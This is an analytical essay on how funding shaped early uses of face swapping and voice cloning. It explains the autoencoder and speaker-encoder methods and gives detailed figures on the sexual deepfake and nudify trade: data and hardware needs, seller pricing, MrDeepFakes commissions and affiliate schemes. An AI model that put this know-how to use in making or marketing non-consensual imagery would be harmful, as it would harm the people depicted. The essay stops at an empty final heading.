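# How Funding Incentives Shaped the First Commercial Uses of Synthetic Media

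## What are face swapping and voice cloning, and what is a staged release?

Face swapping and voice cloning are two ways of making synthetic media, which are images, video or sound that machine learning has generated or altered. Face swapping replaces one person's face with another's in a picture or video. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person's voice to produce new speech in that voice. Both became available to ordinary computer users between 2015 and 2023. Face-swapped video had been the domain of academics and researchers, as Fortune (2018) put it, until late 2017, when a Reddit user released working code that anyone could try.

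That user's name, "deepfakes", became the word for the results. A deepfake is synthetic media showing a real, identifiable person doing or saying something they did not, whether or not anyone meant to deceive or the person agreed. A film studio that puts a young actor's face on an older actor with everyone's permission is therefore making a deepfake. Academic papers usually link the word to deception. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) reviewed 826 papers and found a definition in 659 of them. Deceptive uses appeared in about 95 percent of those 659, and non-deceptive uses in about 17 percent.

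### How the 2017 face swap works

Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, trace the method to the code that the Reddit user published. The method uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder reduces a picture to a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the rebuilt picture is only good if the numbers describe the important features of a face, such as which way it points and whether the mouth is open.

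Face swapping needs one encoder and two decoders. Let A be the person in an existing video and B the person whose face will replace A's. The encoder $E$ processes pictures of both people, while decoder $D_A$ is used only for A and decoder $D_B$ is used only for B.

Software first finds the face in each picture of A and B, crops it and lines it up with the others. *FaceForensics++* (2019), a study of how to detect manipulated video, reports that the open-source version by default uses face pictures 64 pixels across, which the encoder shrinks to a four-by-four grid.

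Training comes next. The program passes a picture of A through E and $D_A$, compares the output with the original, and adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the difference. It does the same for B with E and $D_B$. Many thousands of rounds later, the two reconstructions should roughly hold:

$$D_A(E(x_A)) \approx x_A, \qquad D_B(E(x_B)) \approx x_B$$

Here $x_A$ is any picture of A and $x_B$ any picture of B. *OGAN* (2020), a paper on disrupting deepfakes, gives the error that training reduces. For person A it amounts to

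$$\left\| \left( D_A(E(x_A)) - x_A \right) \odot m \right\|_1$$

which is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels, counted only inside a mask $m$ that marks the face.

So far nobody has swapped anything. The swap is one line, which the program applies to each frame of A's video:

$$x_{\text{swap}} = D_B(E(x_A))$$

The encoder extracts A's expression and pose, and B's decoder uses them to generate B's face with the same expression and pose.

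Alan Zucconi's *Understanding the Technology Behind DeepFakes* (2018) explains why both people have to share one encoder. Two autoencoders trained separately would each develop their own code, so B's decoder could not use the numbers from A's encoder. A shared encoder has to produce numbers that work for both decoders, so those numbers come to represent what the two faces have in common, mainly expression and orientation. B's decoder learns the features specific to B. The method also works on things other than faces, and Zucconi used it to turn apples into kiwis.

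Last, the program pastes the new face into the frame. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes the face-swapping program that became dominant. In that program, this stage includes matching the skin color, blending the edges and sharpening the result. The paper also notes that the two sets of pictures need not match, so two ordinary videos are enough, and B does not have to copy A's expressions or sit for a camera.

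### What a face swap cost

Mirsky and Lee put the requirement at 2,000 to 5,000 portraits. Three minutes of video at thirty frames a second contains enough frames (5,400), but neighboring frames are nearly identical, so a maker needed footage with varied angles and lighting. In 2017, actors and politicians had hours of such footage online, but most private people did not.

Estimates of the computing time differ widely, mainly because of quality. Petrov and colleagues write that a machine with two gigabytes of video memory can complete a swap. For one comparison, they trained their models for about three hours on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card sold for gaming, and got faces 96 pixels across. *OGAN* estimates that training takes several days on high-end graphics processors. In *I created my own deepfake*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2019) reports spending two weeks and 552 dollars.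 His figures are perhaps the most useful, because they cover a whole project by someone new to the software.

University College London (2020) tested several face-swapping programs and found that the output from consumer hardware was "not truly realistic", but warned that an experienced and motivated user with a high-end graphics card could do real damage. Skill and patience were scarcer than equipment. Still, a hobbyist could afford the few hundred dollars needed to begin, so no one needed a grant or an investor, and there was no funder who might have asked what the software was for.

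The original method needs a new training run for each new pair of people, because B's identity is built into B's decoder. Mirsky and Lee list later designs, from 2018 on, that work on faces absent from their training data, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 method that needs only one picture. The 2017 code needs days of computing for every swap. With a general model, a company pays for training once and can then serve each additional customer for very little, which a phone app requires.

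### How voice cloning works

Voice cloning systems of the kind that spread after 2018 began where face swapping ended up, with a general model. One network, the speaker encoder, turns a recording into a fixed list of numbers that sums up how a person sounds. Engineers call the list a speaker embedding. Another network generates speech from two inputs, the text and the embedding:

$$e = g(\text{recording}), \qquad \text{speech} = f(\text{text}, e)$$

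Changing $e$ makes the same sentence come out in a different voice. The speaker's identity is an input, whereas the 2017 face swap required someone to train a decoder for each identity.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built an influential version at Google, described in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*. They trained the speaker encoder on a separate task, deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. The training data was 36 million short utterances from 18,000 speakers in a proprietary collection of voice searches. The encoder reduces any clip to 256 numbers. A synthesizer combines those numbers with the text to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A third network, the vocoder, converts the spectrogram into audible sound. Copying a new voice requires about five seconds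 of speech, with no transcript and no further training.

A rival approach was to retrain an existing speech model a little on the new voice. Arık, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu compared this with using a speaker encoder in *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (2018). Retraining the whole model took between half a minute and five minutes and required storing about 25 million numbers for every voice. The encoder took 1.5 to 3.5 seconds and required storing only 512. Retraining sounded slightly better, but the encoder was the obvious choice for anyone planning to offer thousands of voices.

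The amount of audio needed to synthesize a voice fell steeply. Apple recorded 10 to 20 hours of speech to create Siri, according to Fortune. Arık and colleagues give about 20 hours for a neural model of a single speaker, and about 20 minutes per person for a 2017 model that covered 108 speakers. A year later, a few seconds was enough. In January 2026, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) announced cloning from three seconds of audio, which is shorter than a voicemail greeting.

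The early clones sounded human more convincingly than they resembled the person being cloned. Listeners in the Google study rated similarity on a scale from 1 to 5. Two genuine recordings of one person scored 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25. Clones of voices new to the system scored 3.28, which is closer to the target than another speaker of the same gender but well short of a genuine recording.

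There are now far more systems, and some are small. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen on a standard English test in which a computer scores how closely the clone matches the speaker. A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 0.709, and one with about 0.1 billion scored 0.697. Cloning has also been added to other products. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a video generator that gained the ability from one extra layer and fairly short training, and then matched speakers more closely than five dedicated cloning systems.

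Developers now supply the speech data that users once had to provide for voice cloning. The Qwen models, for example, were trained on more than five million hours of speech. A large company pays for this training once, and if it then publishes the trained model, everyone else can clone voices for the cost of running it.

### Staged release

A staged release widens access to a technology in planned steps, with a check for harm before each step. For a system that generates faces or voices, the steps would look roughly like this:

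1. The developer tests the system in-house and works out how people might misuse it.
2. A few outsiders, under agreement, try to misuse it and report what they managed to do.
3. Selected customers or researchers use it through a service on the developer's own computers, with rules and records of use. The service may include a consent check, a step that verifies that the person whose face or voice is copied has agreed.
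4. The service opens to the public.
5. The developer publishes the code or the trained model, if it ever does.

OpenAI followed a version of this in 2019, when it published its text generator GPT-2 in successively larger sizes. The number of steps matters less than having somebody check the evidence of harm between them, with the power to stop the release. The fifth step differs from the other four because a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, whereas it can close a service.

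The 2017 face-swap code went straight from one person's computer to step five. Voice cloning is a less clear case. Jia and colleagues warned of impersonation without consent in their paper, and they took the sensible precaution of checking that their synthetic voices were easy to tell from real ones. But they also described the system in enough detail for a competent team to build its own, and their result for one model in 2018 doesn't show that later models' voices will be as easy to detect. The Qwen Team released its models under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially.

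### Money and its rivals as explanations

Each check takes time, during which the developer pays staff and may lose users to a less careful competitor. Whether a developer can afford to wait, or wants to, may depend on who funds it.

Developers can earn income as people use the product, either from advertising, which pays for visits, or from sales and commissions, which pay for each subscription or made-to-order picture or video. A developer who relies on either has an immediate reason to let more people in, and loses income with every user whom a consent check turns away. Donations, typically from users grateful for a free tool, also reward popularity, but they constrain the developer less because they come with no contract specifying what to do next.

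Other funding comes before there are any users. Research grants pay for results that other scientists can read and build on, which favors publishing methods and often code. Venture capital investors buy shares in young companies, hoping that a few will grow enough to make up for the many that fail. Their money can keep a company running at a loss for years, which could in principle give it time to be cautious, but they profit only if the company grows. Large companies can fund projects with profits from their other businesses, so they can wait, and they have reputations to lose.

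Google and Baidu employees wrote the two voice-cloning studies of 2018, while seven of the eleven people who signed the *DeepFaceLab* paper gave their affiliation as "freelancer". An affiliation does not reveal who paid for the work, if anyone did, but it seems very unlikely that a corporate release committee was involved with that program.

By most accounts, pornography, entertainment and fraud made up much of the early use of both technologies, and few developers staged their releases. To judge how far money explains this, we can compare four possible explanations that make different predictions.

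If funding was decisive, developers with the same technique but different sources of income should have behaved differently, and uses that paid quickly should have come first. A second possible explanation is demand. Perhaps people simply wanted these things, in which case hobbyists would have made them for nothing before there was money in it. A third is that free code made any developer's caution largely irrelevant, whatever their source of income, because anyone could copy the software. A fourth is that harmful uses spread where laws, platforms and payment firms did not restrict synthetic media, in which case those uses should have shrunk or moved when rules arrived.

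These factors overlap. Free code is part of the reason a face swap cost Timothy Lee 552 dollars rather than the salary of a research team, and at that price a seller can profit from a handful of customers. Evidence that sellers made money is therefore not enough to show that money was the cause. Better evidence comes from cases where only one factor differed, such as two companies selling the same kind of voice clone under different owners, or a website that lost its payment processor but kept its audience.

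## Did pornography, entertainment and fraud really come first?

The usual account, that pornography, entertainment and fraud came first, is about half right. A company in Edinburgh was copying a patient's voice by 2010, and a face-swapping app was near the top of the sales charts in 2016. Sexually explicit deepfakes made without the depicted person's consent appeared in late 2017 and were the first use to cause wide alarm. Fraud with cloned voices came last, as far as anyone can tell.

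The order depends on what "first" means:

| Use | On sale | At large scale | In the public eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices for people losing their speech | By 2010, made to order | No sign of it by 2018 | March 2010, on American television |
| Face swaps and filters for fun | December 2015 | 2016 | Winter of 2015–16 |
| Sexual deepfakes | Free from November 2017; websites with advertising by 2019 | By mid-2019 | Winter of 2017–18 |
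| Fraud with a cloned voice | Not applicable | No sign of it by mid-2019 | 2019 |

### Voices for people losing their speech

People who expect to lose their speech, for instance to motor neurone disease, can record themselves while they still speak clearly, which speech researchers call voice banking. *Automatic personal synthetic voice construction* (Bunnell, Pennington and colleagues, 2005) described software that guided a novice through the recording and then built a synthetic voice from it. Bunnell's laboratory belonged to Nemours, a children's hospital organization in Delaware.

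The term "voice cloning" was in use soon afterwards. In *Combining Statistical Parameteric Speech Synthesis and Unit-Selection for Automatic Voice Cloning* (2008), Aylett and Yamagishi copied George W. Bush's voice from recordings they found on the web. They compared two main methods and a mixture of both, using 10, 40 and 210 minutes of speech.

The older method, unit selection, cuts recordings into short pieces and joins them in a new order. A typical piece covers the passage from one speech sound to the next, so a speaker with 40 sounds needs 40 × 40 = 1,600 pieces. Allowing for stress and phrasing raises the number to 25,600, and including the neighboring sounds raises it above 4 million. Nobody records all of those, and listeners can sometimes hear the joins. The newer method trained a statistical model on more than ten hours of speech from many people, then adjusted it to the target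 speaker. It worked with ten minutes of Bush's speech, which was too little for unit selection, although the result had a buzz. The adjusted model fits the definition of synthetic media, but stitched recordings may not, since they need little machine learning.

Aylett and Yamagishi's clone of Bush's voice read out the opening of "The Emperor's New Clothes", and they do not mention asking his permission. By the definition used here, this was a deepfake, made nine years before the word existed. They named two markets for the technique, virtual celebrity actors and patients who had lost their larynx. A British research council supported the work, and Aylett also worked for CereProc, the Edinburgh company.

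CereProc put a synthetic Bush voice on the web, where visitors could make it say whatever they liked. The film critic Roger Ebert, who had lost his speech in 2006 after cancer surgery, heard about it and asked the company for a voice of his own, according to Inside Science's *Speech Synthesizer Helps Movie Critic* (2010). CereProc built it from about five hours of his television recordings. Ebert demonstrated the voice on *The Oprah Winfrey Show* on March 2, 2010. *Experimental Tech Restores Roger Ebert's Voice* (Heussner, 2010) called the technology "voice cloning".

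Few patients had an archive of recordings like Ebert's, and even his was hard to use because other people interrupted him and films played in the background. Aylett jokes in Scientific American's *Getting Voice* that a duller man would have been less work, since a flat delivery makes the recorded pieces easier to join. In Ebert's case, a joke about a president led to the medical use, so it is hard to separate medicine from entertainment, but Bunnell's laboratory had started earlier, with patients.

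The medical use stayed small. By 2013 a University of Edinburgh project had recorded just over fifteen patients with motor neurone disease and delivered five reconstructed voices. Medical Xpress' *Nemours, Therapy Box create app for kids, adults with speech deficits* (2015) reports the first app to carry such personal voices. For one user, Katie, the laboratory mixed her own speech sounds with more than 800 sentences read by a donor named Ryan. *My-Own-Voice* (Malfrere, Deroo and colleagues, 2016) describes a web service that automated the whole procedure. *New voice banking initiative announced by Project Revoice* (April 2018), from the patients' association MND NSW, lists four commercial services priced from $100 to $4,500. Recording typically took users five to seven hours.

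This business made little money by the standards of phone apps, and hospitals, research grants and charities funded much of it. It had the unusual advantage that a consent check would have turned almost nobody away, because customers were normally having their own voices copied. Patients eventually gained from the general-purpose systems too. *Banking on My Voice*, a first-person account by someone with motor neurone disease, describes how the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs provided a close copy of the writer's voice in 2025, free of charge, from a short old recording.

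### Faces for fun

Laan Labs released Face Swap Live on December 14, 2015. The app swapped the faces of two people in front of a phone camera in real time. Apple (2016) named it among the year's ten top paid iPhone apps, and the list in Fortune (2016) puts it second, behind the party game Heads Up! and ahead of Minecraft.

Free filters probably reached more people. Snapchat, the most downloaded free iPhone app of 2016, had bought the start-up Looksery for its face filters. Facebook owned a rival, MSQRD, which iPhone in Canada's *Apple Shares The Best Apps of 2016* lists as Apple's runner-up for app of the year. On Android, Google (2016) ranked Face Changer 2 first and MSQRD fifth among the year's trending apps. None of these lists gives user numbers, and many people wanted Snapchat mainly for its messages. Still, Face Swap Live did little except swap faces, and enough people paid for it that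 it outsold Minecraft on the iPhone.

These filters were arguably a different technology. They probably used machine learning to find the face and ordinary graphics to move it, and nobody would have mistaken the result for real footage. FaceApp is a better candidate under a strict definition of synthetic media. It reached iPhones in January 2017, about ten months before anyone opened a forum for deepfakes. It used neural networks to make a face in a photograph smile, look older or change gender. The basic app was free, and users could pay for extras.

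### The Reddit forum and what followed

According to *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), the Reddit user "deepfakes" opened a forum on November 2, 2017. Its purpose was to put the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Samantha Cole, a reporter at the online magazine Motherboard, brought it to wider notice that winter. Reddit removed the forum on February 7, 2018. The earliest website devoted to such videos that Ajder and colleagues found was registered that same month.

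Pornography seems to have been the first popular use of the autoencoder method, and of face swaps good enough to hold a viewer's attention for longer than a brief joke. Other uses of similar quality came later. In 2018, BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele made a deepfake of Barack Obama to warn people about the technology. MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* collects examples from 2020, including a documentary that disguised 23 people with other people's faces to protect them from persecution in Chechnya. The streaming service Hulu put athletes' faces on body doubles for an advertisement during lockdown.

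Fraud is harder to date because criminals hide it. A British energy firm reportedly lost $243,000 to a caller with a cloned voice in March 2019, but Ajder and colleagues note that nobody had released a recording to prove it. Earlier cases may have been mistaken for ordinary impersonation. People had feared such misuse since at least September 2007, when BBC News ran a story, cited by Aylett and Yamagishi, headlined "Scientists warn of 'vocal terror'".

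The early cases suggest that income is a better guide to which uses grew than to which were tried first. Sexual deepfakes started with free code and a free forum rather than a seller, which favors demand as the explanation. Voices for patients also came early, and they earned little. Face Swap Live fits the funding explanation best, since customers paid from the start and it ranked near the top of the chart within a year.

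### Where the figure of 96 percent comes from

The much-quoted claim that 96 percent of deepfakes are pornographic comes from a single count in 2019. Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company, made the count in June and July of that year. They found 14,678 deepfake videos, up from 7,964 in December 2018, an increase of 84 percent that they describe as almost 100 percent. Websites devoted to deepfake pornography hosted 13,254 of the videos and mainstream pornography sites another 802. Together these 14,056 pornographic videos made up 96 percent of the total, leaving 622 of other kinds. The top four dedicated sites had recorded more than 134 million views.

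The team found the dedicated sites through Google searches for deepfake pornography and through links on deepfake forums. It counted everything on them, although some videos on two of the sites may not have involved machine learning. The team also searched for the word "deepfake" on the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites. It looked for non-pornographic videos on YouTube, Vimeo, Dailymotion and LiveLeak. Searching YouTube mostly produced videos about deepfakes, so there it counted only channels that exclusively or largely published deepfakes.

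These were sensible choices for a small team, but they made the result depend on which videos were called deepfakes. People who made pornography with the method kept using that name, which came from the Reddit user. Friends who swapped faces on a phone and posted the clip had no reason to use it, and neither did a film studio that put a younger face on an actor, so their clips would normally have been left out of the count.

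A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If the team missed $u$ non-pornographic videos and no pornographic ones, the true pornographic share was

$$\frac{14{,}056}{14{,}678 + u}$$

which falls to one half when $u$ is 13,434. Users of a best-selling phone app could well have made that many clips in a day. Whether those clips belong in the total depends on whether a crude filter counts as a deepfake, and the answer to that settles the percentage more than any counting does.

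The audit had omissions on the other side as well. Ajder admits in IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that the team largely skipped the dark web and did not look much beyond English-language sites. Privately shared videos were out of reach, as were still pictures, including those from nudify apps such as DeepNude, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

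The findings about victims need similar care. Ajder and colleagues report that every person in the pornographic videos they analyzed was a woman and that 99 percent worked in entertainment. On the YouTube channels, 61 percent were men. The team determined each person's gender and profession by looking up names from the videos' titles in Wikidata, a public database that mainly covers well-known people. Private individuals would rarely have appeared there, and videos of them are also less likely to be on public sites under their names. The finding that nearly all the victims were performers is therefore weak evidence of who else suffered this abuse.

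Deeptrace sold deepfake detection and monitoring, so it stood to gain from a large and growing number. That interest does not make its count wrong, and the company published its methods in some detail. But it withheld the names of the sites, reasonably, to avoid advertising them, so outsiders could not repeat the count. Siwei Lyu and Siddharth Garg, who study manipulated media, told IEEE Spectrum that a university should lead the next effort, with peer review. At the end of 2020, MIT Technology Review still wrote that the "vast majority" of deepfakes were pornographic, without giving a figure.

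I would not throw the count out.

None of these faults could reverse a margin of 14,056 to 622 among videos that people posted publicly in 2019 and called deepfakes, but those videos cannot represent synthetic media as a whole.

### Does pornography always adopt new media first?

Some historians would have predicted the Reddit forum. Coopersmith (2000), in *Pornography, videotape and the Internet*, argues that pornography helps new media spread while they are still expensive, because its buyers accept the high price in return for more privacy and easier access. As prices fall and other customers arrive, pornography's share of the market shrinks, even if the amount of it keeps growing. Cheap equipment also lets people who watch pornography make their own.

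Video cassettes are the main example. American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* summarizes figures from Coopersmith's research. Sexually explicit tapes went on sale in 1977, a year before ordinary Hollywood films, and for the next few years made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold. By the mid-1980s their share was below 25 percent. Minitel, a French network that preceded the web, followed a similar course, and a third to a half of its early traffic was sexual. Pornographers were also early to sell online and helped develop ways to verify payments.

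This history is popular, but the evidence for it is patchy. *The Death and Life of the Back Room* (Alilunas, 2010) cites early estimates that adult tapes made up as much as half of all rentals, but warns that histories of the subject often lack sources. The best-known story, that pornography decided the contest between the VHS and Betamax cassette formats, is probably false. *The Irresistible Rise of Porn* (Bakker and Taalas, 2007) repeats it while conceding that "reliable empirical documentation is still pretty hard to find". Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech* discusses a book by Patchen Barss, who found plenty of pornography on Betamax and blamed the format's defeat on tapes that held only an hour. Barss does support the more modest claim that customers who paid high prices for pornography helped keep the video business alive in 1979, when fewer than one American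 household in a hundred had a video recorder.

Selection bias is also a problem, because people remember the technologies that succeeded. Many pornography producers preferred HD-DVD to Blu-ray, but HD-DVD lost. Pornography did not make 3D television succeed either.

Parts of Coopersmith's account fit face swapping well. A person could make or watch a sexual deepfake in private, and the makers and the audience overlapped from the beginning. Ajder and colleagues found 20 forums and communities for making deepfakes. The 13 that disclosed their size had a combined 95,791 memberships, though some people will have joined more than one.

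The part about paying customers fits sexual deepfakes badly. Buyers of explicit tapes helped pay for an expensive new machine, but the makers of the first sexual deepfakes used methods from published research and graphics cards that demand from gamers had already made a mass product. The established pornography business also had a small role, at least as a host, since mainstream pornography sites held under 6 percent of the pornographic deepfakes in Deeptrace's count.

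Pornography had been hard to get before the video recorder, but it no longer was in 2017. The forum offered pornography of particular women who had never agreed to appear in it, and the video titles usually included their names. It therefore met a different demand from the one in Coopersmith's history, and a consent check would have eliminated the product.

Voice cloning hardly fits the pattern. Its early developers had patients, celebrities and satire in mind, and they did not mention pornography when they described the market.

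Coopersmith's prediction that pornography's share would shrink is difficult to test. Pornography made up 96 percent of deepfake videos in both December 2018 and July 2019, according to IEEE Spectrum, but seven months is a short time. The share also depends on what people call a deepfake. Advertisers and film studios that use face swapping tend to call it a visual effect, so pornography could remain 96 percent of everything called a deepfake while becoming a small part of synthetic media.

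## How did sexual deepfakes make money without investors?

A new software company normally has to spend money on building a product, running it and finding customers before it earns any. Sellers of sexual deepfakes used free code for the product and put off most of the other costs until customers had paid, so they could start with little more than a gaming graphics card.

### Free code and unpaid help

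The Reddit user's face-swapping program soon reached GitHub, the main website for sharing software, where volunteers improved it. By mid-2019, users had given one version 20,000 stars, GitHub's mark of approval. Ajder and colleagues compare this following with that of industrial projects.

Many people who used the software for pornography gathered at MrDeepFakes, a video site and forum that opened in 2018 and closed in 2025. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) collected its public pages in October and November 2023 for *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*. By then the site listed 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion total views, and the forum had about 611,000 accounts.

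More than half of the forum's threads were about tools for making videos. Four in five questions got an answer, typically within three and a half hours. A software company would have had to pay staff to answer them, though some of the forum's helpers were looking for customers, and one offered private tutoring.

Pictures were the scarcest input. The forum's guides recommended 3,000 to 15,000 images of the person to be depicted, and sorting them was tedious, so members shared finished collections, which they called facesets. They asked for money in only two of the 711 threads about sharing facesets, but they mostly shared facesets that already existed. Members requested new ones in 326 threads, and about 8 percent of those threads received a link to any files.

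Forum members also used free research to make pornography. They linked to 141 code repositories, 60 of which were tied to published academic papers, and other people had presumably funded that research. For hardware, a moderator recommended a mid-range gaming card or an older one bought secondhand. Members who could not afford either used free time on Google Colab, which runs code on Google's computers, although Google banned the training of deepfakes there in May 2022.

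### What sellers charged in 2019

Ajder and colleagues found two kinds of seller in 2019. Some ran websites that made deepfakes from pictures customers sent in. Prices started at $2.99 a video, and one site required 250 photographs and two days of processing. Others were individuals who advertised on forums and general marketplaces. They charged around $30 for a custom face swap and $10 per 50 words of cloned speech. Not all of this work was sexual.

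Site owners could also earn money without making videos themselves. Every website devoted to deepfake pornography that Ajder and colleagues found in 2019 carried advertising. Members supplied the videos, so the owner's main expense was keeping the site online.

### DeepNude

DeepNude, an early nudify app, attracted customers with a free version that covered each result with a large watermark. A $50 license removed the watermark and left a small label reading "fake". The creators opened their website on June 23, 2019, with versions for Windows and Linux. The program took about 30 seconds per photograph and did not work on men because its creators had trained it only on pictures of women. Customers ran it on their own computers, so each additional user cost the creators little beyond the expense of the download.

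On June 27, Samantha Cole wrote about DeepNude in Motherboard. So many people then tried to download the app that its website failed in less than a day. The creators reported 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users for June, most of them probably within those 24 hours. They announced that they would not release any more versions because "the world is not ready for DeepNude".

On July 19 they put DeepNude up for sale on an online business marketplace for $30,000, and an anonymous buyer took it. That was the asking price, and the buyer may have paid less. In licenses, it comes to

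$$\frac{30{,}000}{50} = 600, \qquad \frac{600}{95{,}464} \approx 0.6\%$$

Excluding fees and hosting, a buyer who paid in full needed six of every thousand June users to buy a license to recover the purchase price. Actual sales are unknown.

Thirty thousand dollars still seems cheap for a program that had gained nearly 100,000 users in about a week, probably because the buyer could not get exclusive use of it. Others were already repackaging the software and distributing it through code repositories and file-sharing sites. Two new websites sold what they called an improved version, at prices from $1 a photograph to $20 for a month of unlimited use. The creators gave up their own sales by withdrawing the app but barely reduced the supply. This is good evidence that free copying makes a developer's caution irrelevant, at least when the caution comes after the release.

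### How MrDeepFakes joined buyers to sellers

MrDeepFakes was a more durable business, and it worked rather like a freelance marketplace. A buyer opened a thread describing the video they wanted, often with links to pictures of the woman. Sellers replied with samples of their work or offered to talk privately, and the two sides usually agreed on a price out of public view. Han and colleagues counted 830 requests that offered payment and 411 that did not.

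Buyers had reason to worry about being cheated, so the site gave trusted makers a badge. Applicants had to show that they owned the necessary data or software, explain how they worked and have at least three videos on the site. The 488 people who passed could sell downloads and advertise on the forum, and their uploads skipped moderation. Free videos also served as advertisements, and about a quarter of video descriptions invited viewers to get in touch.

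Only 58 posts mentioned a price that a buyer or seller would accept. Sellers advertised an average price of $87.50, but offers ranged from $1 for a one-minute clip to $1,500 for a scene so difficult that a moderator recommended hiring a film professional. Moderators warned buyers against anything under $50, though some moderators sold videos themselves and stood to gain from higher prices. Buyers would pay more for a video of a man because the forum had few facesets (collections of face pictures) of men, while women's pictures were shared freely.

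Sellers had other income too. The site sold tokens at $1.99 per hundred, payable in Bitcoin, and viewers could download a video for $2 to $32 worth of tokens. Makers also took donations, and many linked to their pages on mainstream payment and subscription services. Han and colleagues found 292 Bitcoin addresses for donations, a fifth of which had received at least $1,000, but they could not tell which payments were related to deepfakes.

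The visible trade was small. If sellers had fulfilled all 830 paid requests at the average price, they would have earned

$$830 \times \$87.50 \approx \$73{,}000$$

over about five years, to be divided among everyone who sold. The true figure could be several times higher, because more than 90 percent of buyers posted only one request and satisfied customers could go back to the same seller in private. Even so, few people can have made a living from commissions. One seller who replied to 531 requests may have been an exception.

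The site's owner was probably better placed to make money. Nobody has measured the site's income, but at an assumed one dollar of advertising per thousand views, 1.5 billion views would bring in $1.5 million. Even if that assumption is badly off, the audience would still look more valuable than the commissions. The owner gained from every new video, whoever appeared in it, and the site's rules were accordingly loose in practice. They allowed only celebrities with a large following, yet of the 1,942 people whom Han and colleagues examined, 271 fell far below the threshold.

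The forum handled consent inconsistently. One member asked for a deepfake of themselves and offered to give consent, and a moderator replied that some makers would first want proof of identity. When another member asked for a video of someone described as their partner, moderators left the request up, and the member sent a few photographs and had the result within a week.

The 411 unpaid requests allow a rough estimate of how much the forum depended on money. Sellers answered 95 percent of paid requests, with a median wait of 16 hours. Unpaid requests got a reply 73 percent of the time, with a median wait of five days. A person with no money could therefore still expect an answer, and possibly a video. Some members thought of themselves as artists or as contributors to a community. Demand and free code could apparently have sustained a forum like this one without any sales, although it would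 have been slower and probably smaller.

### From commissions to subscriptions

Older face swaps took skill and many pictures of the person, which gave private people some protection and kept prices up. Diffusion models reduced both requirements. They generate a picture by removing noise from a random pattern step by step, and they can redraw one part of a photograph to match the rest. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nudes on the message board 4chan, attributes a large increase in the scope and scale of the abuse to these models.

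Some diffusion models were free to download. *A Revealing Picture*, a 2023 report by the network analysis company Graphika, called them the main reason for the trade's growth. It counted at least a million users in 52 Telegram groups that gave access to fake nudes. Customers could have run the models themselves, but that was slow and sometimes expensive, so sellers offered a more convenient service.

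*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) identifies eleven kinds of technology that the trade relies on, from training data and models to search engines, hosting and payment processors. A seller needs to build only one of them, the page where the customer uploads a photograph, and can get the rest free or rent it.

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) audited 20 nudification websites that still worked in July 2024, out of 24 found through lists kept by campaigning organizations and articles that ranked nudify apps. Researchers went through each site page by page, recording features and prices. They uploaded no photographs and bought nothing, so the audit covers what the sites promised and charged, but not how many customers they had.

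All 20 sites were businesses. Eight produced a free nude but charged customers to remove a blur or large watermark, much as DeepNude had done five years earlier. Nineteen generated images automatically and charged an average of 31 cents per image at their cheapest paid tier, with prices ranging from 6 cents to a dollar. The remaining site passed each photograph to a human "expert" and charged $20.

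A later article, *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), gives the average price per image as 64 cents. The original audit's lower figure looks more reliable, because its averages for different kinds of subscription all lie between 30 and 35 cents. The article also compares its figure with the $87.50 charged on MrDeepFakes. The difference is real, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates it because the lower price is for a single still image and the higher one is for a custom video.

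Subscriptions came in three forms:

- Eight sites charged more for extra features, such as higher quality or no watermark.
- Seven sold roughly the same features at every level, with more images and cheaper top-ups for those who paid more.
- Four charged one price for everything, about $16 a month on average.

In each case the customer paid before the site did most of the computing, so the site did not need a bank or an investor to fund that work in advance.

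Marketing worked the same way. Eight sites had affiliate programs, which ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) describes as paying outsiders a commission for the visitors or paying users they bring in through a tracked link. Six of the eight disclosed their rates, which ran from 25 to 50 percent of the revenue. At 40 percent, an affiliate who brought in one $16 subscriber would receive $6.40, and the site would keep $9.60. If nobody subscribed, the site would owe nothing. A company with investors might have preferred to buy advertisements rather than give up as much as half of the revenue, but affiliate programs let a seller without capital market its site without paying upfront.

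Another five sites gave ordinary users two or three free images for each new account they brought in. Seven sites put a watermark on their images, which could advertise the service, and charged extra to remove it.

Five sites sold access to their models through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, so newcomers could open nudify sites without a model of their own. Access cost from $20 to $299, and the most expensive package was a monthly subscription that included an account manager and a marketing plan. Of the 20 sites, 17 accepted cryptocurrency, eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards.

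Ten of the 20 sites stated in their terms of service that users needed the consent of the person in the photograph, and seven of those also mentioned consent during the steps for making an image. None verified consent. Nineteen of the 20 openly specialized in undressing women, and one used the phrase "girl of your dreams".

Money seems to have mattered more here than on the forum. Hobbyists had fulfilled requests for free, but nobody in Gibson and colleagues' sample gave away a clean image. Commissions and resale also gave outsiders a financial reason to recruit people who might never have looked for a forum.

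### Two estimates of the trade's income

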